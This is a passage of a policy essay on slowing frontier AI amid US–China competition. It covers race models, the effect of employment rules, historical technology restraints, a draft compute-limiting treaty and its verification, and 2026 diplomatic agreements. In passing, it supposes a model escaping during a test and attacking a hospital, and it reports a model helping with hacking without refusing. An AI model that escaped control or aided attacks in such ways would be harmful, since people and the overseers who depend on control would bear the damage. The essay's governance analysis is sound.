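If the leader's level of safety is s, the follower can overtake it by being less careful by slightly more than Δ, the leader's advantage. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while the leader's victory is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is the enmity between them. The leader can therefore be no more careful than s = Δ/e, the point at which the two are equal. With an advantage of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the chance falls to 20%.

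The formula supports Amodei's view that a larger lead leaves more room for caution. But less hostility also leaves more room for caution, and policies meant to widen the lead may increase hostility. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can make a disaster more likely. They found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, because teams that know they are almost level take almost no precautions. Their model assumes one race with one winner, which fits a sudden breakthrough better than the steady series of releases so far.

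### Weighing the lead against the danger

According to Arbel and Tokson, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

Whether he is right depends on quantities nobody has measured. Suppose a delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and raise the chance of losing the lead by five. The delay would be worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as losing the lead. Someone who fears human extinction will easily accept that it would be, but someone who thinks the worst likely accident is an expensive cyberattack may not.

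The US government has sometimes been willing to slow AI down. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks, fearing that people could get around their safeguards against hacking. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that the government used export control law because there was no law specific to AI safety. Trump's adviser David Sacks has also told AI companies that he would support them if they slowed down voluntarily. But if all the leading companies did so, the United States would lose as much of its lead as under a law imposing the same delay.

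In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that giving up safety rules for speed fails even as a security policy. He says it rests on three assumptions: the lead will last, regulation slows innovation, and moving faster makes a country safer.

He answers the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between US and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The 2026 estimates support him less, since Chinese models have remained months behind. On innovation, he points out that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and cites a research review which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. That reasoning may apply to safety tests and audits, but not to a moratorium, whose purpose is to slow development.

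Abiri's security argument is the most persuasive. If the United States drops its safeguards to stay ahead and China copies its models a few months later, both countries end up with more dangerous AI, and so may terrorists who download an open-weight version. In the joint test, Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without refusing. A short delay to test a model or protect it from theft could therefore make the United States safer even if it shrank its lead.

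### Whether job rules would slow the frontier

A rule about jobs could slow frontier AI by reducing AI companies' revenue, discouraging investors, depriving developers of useful data or delaying the armed forces' adoption of AI.

#### Revenue

Employers pay for AI models, and some of that money buys computing power to train new ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the top US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If a company's computing power falls by a fraction x, it should fall behind its previous schedule by about

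3.25 × log₂(1 / (1 − x)) months

The table applies this to three restrictions and compares them with a moratorium. The revenue losses are made-up examples, and the calculation assumes that companies cut their computing power by the same percentage that their revenue falls.

| Restriction | Assumed loss of revenue | Setback from lost revenue | Direct limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must review dismissals | 0.1% | A few hours | None |
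| Ban on AI in one occupation | 2% | 3 days | None |
| Tax on tokens | 10% | 15 days | None |
| Six-month training moratorium | None at first | None at first | Up to 6 months |

The review rule hardly matters to AI companies, because an employer still buys the software and pays someone to check its output. The rule might even prevent some lawsuits that would discourage other employers from buying. A ban in one occupation, such as claims handling, removes a whole group of customers, but a small one, and the loss would be smaller still if only one state passed the ban.

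A token tax applies to every customer in the country. AI companies lose little if employers keep buying at the higher price, but companies that absorb a 10% tax themselves lose 10% of their revenue. The tax might also push some employers towards open-weight Chinese models, though the developers of those models would earn little from them. ChinaTalk similarly argues that revenue lost by US companies would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. The review rule and the occupational ban favour neither country's models, since they apply to an employer whichever model it uses.

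US companies would have to lose more than three-quarters of their computing power for lost revenue alone to erase a seven-month lead. No job rule that a US government has enacted comes close to causing a loss that large. A national ban on replacing any worker with AI might, because it would remove much of what employers are paying for.

These figures are rough because they rest on how models have improved with computing power in the past, and computing power may matter more once AI does most of the research. In the short term, the effect could also be the opposite. A rule that reduced demand for AI in offices might briefly leave developers with more computing power for research, because chips not used to serve customers can be used for training.

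#### Investment, data and military use

AI companies also spend money raised from investors, who care about future sales. Private investment in US AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed figure for China, although Business Today notes that state funding makes China's total higher. Investors react to talk of slowing frontier AI development. Shares in some chip companies fell by up to 7% after the calls for a slowdown, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Requiring a person to check dismissals gives investors little reason to sell. A national ban on AI in one occupation might worry them more than the lost sales would justify if they expected bans in other occupations.

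Developers also learn from workplace use where their models fail. Qian cites an estimate that by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will devote 55% of their computing power to post-training, which improves a model after its initial training. This stage often relies on specialised examples of skilled work. A ban on AI in claims handling would leave developers with fewer such examples from insurers, but they could still pay former clerks to create them, and many businesses don't let AI companies train on their records anyway. Human review might produce better data than full automation, because reviewers who correct the software also record its mistakes.

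Civilian use of AI contributes to military strength indirectly. Prasad and Welch point to the Second World War, when the large American car industry helped to produce tanks and planes. Widespread civilian use of AI might similarly give the armed forces more suppliers and experienced staff. A token tax or a ban covering many occupations could slightly reduce both. But insurers' claims software would be much less useful in a war than car factories were, and the armed forces can buy frontier models whether or not insurers do. A training moratorium is different because it would delay the models themselves, unless it exempted military work.

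#### Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion

Rules on AI in employment could affect national power even if they didn't slow the development of the most advanced AI. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power less by inventing an important technology than by spreading it through their economies. For example, Germany led the world in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States overtook the other powers because it used new machinery in more industries. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in parts of electronics, while the United States made wider use of computers.

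Ding's work is a good reply to officials who treat a few months' lead in models as decisive. If he is right, the United States could delay its next model and still gain on China by making better use of the models it has. Parrack's proposal would do this by slowing research while companies continued to sell AI.

But the same argument counts against slowing the use of AI at work. A rule that kept AI out of many occupations would slow diffusion even if it never delayed a training run. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) puts it ahead in physical AI, which includes robots. The Justice Department's claim that laws like Colorado's threaten security by discouraging adoption makes more sense as a point about diffusion than about the frontier.

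This argument is stronger against rules that prevent more adoption. The changes Ding describes took decades and affected whole economies, so a two-year delay in one occupation would probably make little difference. Requiring a person to review dismissals prevents almost no adoption. The argument applies more strongly to New York's LOADinG Act, which stops most public employers from giving their employees' work to software, and would apply even more strongly to a similar law for private companies.

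Ding also stresses that diffusion needs many people with the skills to apply the technology. If companies stop hiring beginners because AI can do their tasks, fewer people will learn those skills at work. A government that followed Ding's advice would therefore have a reason to subsidise training and entry-level jobs.

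## Technologies held back by law or treaty, and what an AI agreement would need

If the United States and China agreed to slow frontier AI, and each could check that the other was complying, neither would have to fear that its rival was using the delay to get ahead. They have no such agreement, but governments and scientists have restrained other technologies they considered dangerous or wrong, with mixed results. The cases below are a better guide to whether limits on frontier AI could last than bans on labour-saving machines, which were mostly meant to protect jobs.

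### Choosing the cases

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people hold back valuable technologies more often than many AI researchers assume. Her examples include human cloning, nuclear energy and some medical research. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by her figures the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. AI Impacts has since collected more cases of what it calls "resisted technological temptations".

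A list of successes proves that restraint is possible, but it can't show what makes restraint work without a comparison to failures. If scientists had called for restraint in eight of ten successes and 40 of 50 failures, the share would be 80% in both groups, so their support wouldn't help predict the result. Some apparent successes may also involve technologies that few people wanted. Grace acknowledges that governments may have given up certain weapons because they weren't very useful.

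The cases here meet three conditions, whether or not the restraint worked. Somebody tried to hold the technology back because it seemed dangerous or wrong. The attempt took a definite form, such as a law, treaty, formal proposal or organised pause. Somebody who could use the technology, or soon could, had a reason to want it. These are still a small selection of famous cases.

### Genetic research

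In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer genes. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, but still barred the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers did not appear.

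The pause lasted about seven months. It was easier to organise because most of the laboratories relied on public money and no company yet had a product to sell.

Human cloning became a realistic prospect in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child, though the United States has no federal ban and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning isn't binding. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. The bans haven't had to suppress much demand, since cloning often fails in animals and few people want a genetic copy of themselves.

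More people might want heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child can pass on, because it could spare a family an inherited disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. His small team had broken a widely shared rule, and most of the world found out only after the birth. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The restraint may not last, because in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

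### Nuclear power

Nuclear power grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 turned many voters against nuclear power, and stricter safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023.

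Regulation explains only part of the decline in nuclear construction. American reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and construction costs were rising. France kept building through the 1980s, and China is building many reactors now. The countries that stopped building could burn coal and gas instead.

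### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

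*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them discuss this failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics.

Later treaties required less. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the others' territory, for example by sampling the air for fallout. They couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so those tests remained legal and the superpowers kept developing new weapons. A 1974 treaty limited US and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons.

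The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, accepted inspections and kept access to peaceful nuclear technology. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine do, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

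### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already renounced germ weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and didn't want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap alternative.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but couldn't prove it. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain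 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

### Which conditions favoured restraint

The ratings in the table are rough judgements about conditions when each restraint began.

| Case | Military value | Commercial value | Ease of detection | Capable actors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Uncertain | Unproven | Hard, except for colleagues | Dozens of laboratories | Held for about seven months |
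| Human cloning | Low | Low | Hard before a birth | Few at first | No proven violation |
| Heritable gene editing | Low | Potentially high | Hard before a birth | Many laboratories | Broken in 2018, but still rare |
| Nuclear power | Indirect | High | Easy | Dozens of countries | Slowed in some countries |
| Baruch Plan | Very high | Uncertain | Possible with inspectors | One country, with others close behind | Never adopted |
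| 1963 test ban | High | Very low | Easy | Four countries, soon five | Tests moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Very high | Low for bombs, high for reactors | Moderate, with inspections | A growing number of countries | Slowed the spread |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Disputed | Low for weapons, high for related research | Very hard | Dozens of countries | Soviet Union secretly broke it |

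The 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention are the most useful treaties to compare, because the same superpowers signed both within a decade. The Soviet Union largely kept the test ban, which other countries could monitor from outside its borders, but broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which they could not monitor that way. Ease of detection is probably only part of the explanation, since the test ban also left the Soviet Union a legal way to keep testing.

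The Baruch Plan failed even though inspectors could have found large uranium plants, because the Soviet Union thought the bargain was unfair. Bans on cloning have lasted with almost no inspection because so few people want to break them. These cases suggest that a restraint can survive if demand is weak, but needs a good chance of catching violators and terms that rivals consider fair if demand is strong.

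### AI's unusually broad benefits

Few of the technologies in the table promised gains as broad and immediate as AI's, which is the strongest reason to doubt that their history applies to AI. Ordinary voters lost nothing when atmospheric nuclear tests were banned, and a ban on human cloning disappoints very few people. But a quarter of American workplaces already use AI, and their managers would notice if better models stopped arriving. Nuclear power had comparably broad uses, but voters who rejected it could still get electricity from other sources.

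The vaccine example is a partial answer, because the trials might have led to a vaccine that saved many lives. But the people it would have saved didn't know who they were, and no rich industry campaigned for them. A restraint therefore has to overcome organised demand rather than total benefit. AI has very strong organised demand, from the companies that sell it and from the employers and armed forces that use it.

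Governments can weaken the objection by restricting only part of a technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did this when it allowed civilian reactors, and an AI agreement could let everyone keep today's models while stopping companies from training more capable ones. Customers would lose only future benefits, but those might include new medicines, so the loss could still be enormous.

### How AI compares

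The same conditions look very different for frontier training and for the use of AI to replace workers.

| Condition | Training frontier models | Replacing workers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High | Mostly indirect |
| Commercial value | Very high | High for some employers |
| Ease of detection | Large data centres are easy to find, but their work is hard to identify | Employers are easy to find, but their reasons for cutting jobs are hard to prove |
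| Capable actors | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China | Millions of employers |
| Need for foreign agreement | Strong | Weak for local work, stronger for work that can move abroad |

Frontier AI has the kind of military value that defeated the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and it has far more commercial value. The main advantage for negotiators is that few companies can build it. Rules about jobs don't need a treaty in the same way, because a city can require human taxi drivers without checking what other countries do.

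Many critics think AI is too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to be useful. AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, and nothing has united governments as the destruction of Hiroshima did. Hatz replies that the differences can be instructive. For example, many researchers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Some of them have proposed controls on chips instead because they worked out why the agency's methods would fail for software.

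Nuclear history also suggests that secrecy is hard to maintain. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues not to publish their research on fission. A 2015 study by Grace found that these efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Toby Ord concludes that a leading AI developer shouldn't leave safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system, because rivals would learn its main ideas and stay close behind, leaving it little time.

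The shock of the atomic bomb briefly made leaders willing to consider drastic proposals, in a period Zaidi and Dafoe date to between 1944 and 1951. AI has produced smaller shocks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who called the attack on Hugging Face the "most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control of AI could look like. The think tank wanted US officials to open talks with China by briefing it on the attack.

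### What an agreement would have to limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has drafted a detailed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

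The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ on further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

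The treaty's upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about three times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict which abilities a new model will have, and because better methods will let developers do more with the same computation. The coalition could make exceptions for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

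The treaty would also prohibit research that made general-purpose AI more capable or helped people evade the monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on computation would eventually fail without research restrictions.

Like any halt to training, the treaty would let employers keep using existing AI, so it would mainly protect people whose work only a better model could do. Scher and colleagues mention mass unemployment among the problems a halt would give governments time to address, and suggest that leaders could require progress on it before lifting the restrictions.

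The draft may already need stronger limits. It concentrates on training because its designers wanted to stop before AI could do much of AI research. They warn that after that point, governments would also have to control how people used existing models. Amodei says AI is now speeding up the development of its successors. An agreement signed today might therefore have to restrict how AI companies use current models internally, while still letting a call centre use them to answer customers.

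### How countries could check compliance

Governments could verify compliance with a treaty by tracking AI chips, as a domestic regulator could to enforce a moratorium. But they couldn't rely on a rival's records and would want to inspect the chips themselves.

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to find its large groups of AI chips and move them to declared sites. A group would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would update its list of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors confirmed they had been destroyed.

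Inspectors at the sites would try to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They would need continuing physical access at first, though tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips might later reduce the number of visits. Governments would combine sales records, intelligence, electricity-use data and tips from whistleblowers to find undeclared sites.

Research would be harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview some of them and reward those who reported violations. But Biopreparat kept its secret from 1973 or 1974 until 1989, even though it employed about that many people. Soviet scientists, however, couldn't easily leave the country or talk to foreigners.

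Specialists disagree about how well such checks would work. In Hatz's review, Baker argues that they could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips but note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Anyone who has a trained model's file can also copy it, a problem with no nuclear equivalent.

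### Objections to the treaty

#### Secrecy

According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that pace, 400 chips, costing about $12.5 million at 2025 prices, could perform 10²⁴ in four weeks. An intelligence agency could hide that many chips in an ordinary office building. Performing 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take about 40,000 chips, costing $1.25 billion, and would be much harder to hide. The treaty is therefore more likely to catch a project as big as today's frontier training runs than one only slightly over its limit.

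Honest countries would have a different worry about secrecy. Chinese inspectors would see the code for some American training runs, and American inspectors would see Chinese code. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away and calls for a record of what they look at, but they could still remember a useful idea.

#### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train. It shows how long a group of 16 H100 chips, just small enough to escape monitoring, would need to train an equally capable model if research continued.

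| Years of further research | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | About 23 months |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | About 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 11 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 26 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After four years, a small company could do in nine days what had once taken almost two years. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The research ban is meant to prevent such advances, but inspectors would find it the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

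#### Enforcement

The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. This might work against a small country, but it would be dangerous against China or the United States, because an attack on either country's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. In practice, each would probably try to deter the other from cheating by threatening to resume training itself.

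*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, accepts nuclear arms control as a model for setting red lines but not for enforcing them. It notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced advanced chips for a Huawei phone despite US restrictions on chip exports. This shows that the controls are imperfect, but not that China could quickly make enough chips for frontier training, and most of the world's AI chips still come from Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

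#### Fairness

The Baruch Plan failed partly because it seemed to protect the leader's advantage. Scher and colleagues say that their treaty would give up the American lead, since the United States could no longer extend it. But China might conclude that the treaty would preserve that lead, because American companies could keep using the better models they had already trained, while Chinese companies could no longer legally train models to match them. The United States might have to share access to its models to get China's agreement, and it would be hard to persuade Congress to accept that.

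### What governments have agreed or proposed

Neither the US–China hotline for AI incidents nor Britain's proposed Manchester Compact delays AI. The hotline is for communicating after something has gone wrong, and the compact would cover oversight and safety checks.

#### The US–China hotline

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House published a fact sheet announcing "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. The two countries also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both agreements the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

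Suppose a Chinese model escaped during a test and attacked an American hospital's computers. Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington and explain that the attack was an accident, which might prevent retaliation. But the agreement wouldn't require the Chinese company to stop training the model. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

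The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped them communicate in later crises, but the Soviet nuclear stockpile still grew about tenfold by the mid-1980s.

The Center for American Progress had wanted the US and China to go further by defining which AI dangers would justify slowing down and forming a working group on the pace of development. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the US side, had ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

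In November Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two countries compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared tests could help with a later agreement, because each side would need to know what the other meant by a dangerous model.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed not to let AI start major military actions without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rule limits how armed forces use AI but leaves companies free to train more capable models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article argues that such a rule needs little trust, because a military that lets its own systems escalate a conflict endangers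 itself first. The argument is less convincing for missile defence, where a few seconds may matter and each side may suspect the other of leaving the person out.

#### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham hopes G20 members will approve the agreement at a summit in Manchester on November 27 and 28 that year (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

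10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Like the White House Accord, these aims include no limit on training and no waiting period before release. They also wouldn't stop an employer from replacing staff with AI. The independent checks could delay releases if governments later required models to pass them first, but Burnham hasn't proposed that.

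Burnham's advisers at Britain's AI Security Institute told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That gave him a reason to ask for more, and he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act.

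The United States may not sign even this much. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. La Nación's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the US government's AI testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.
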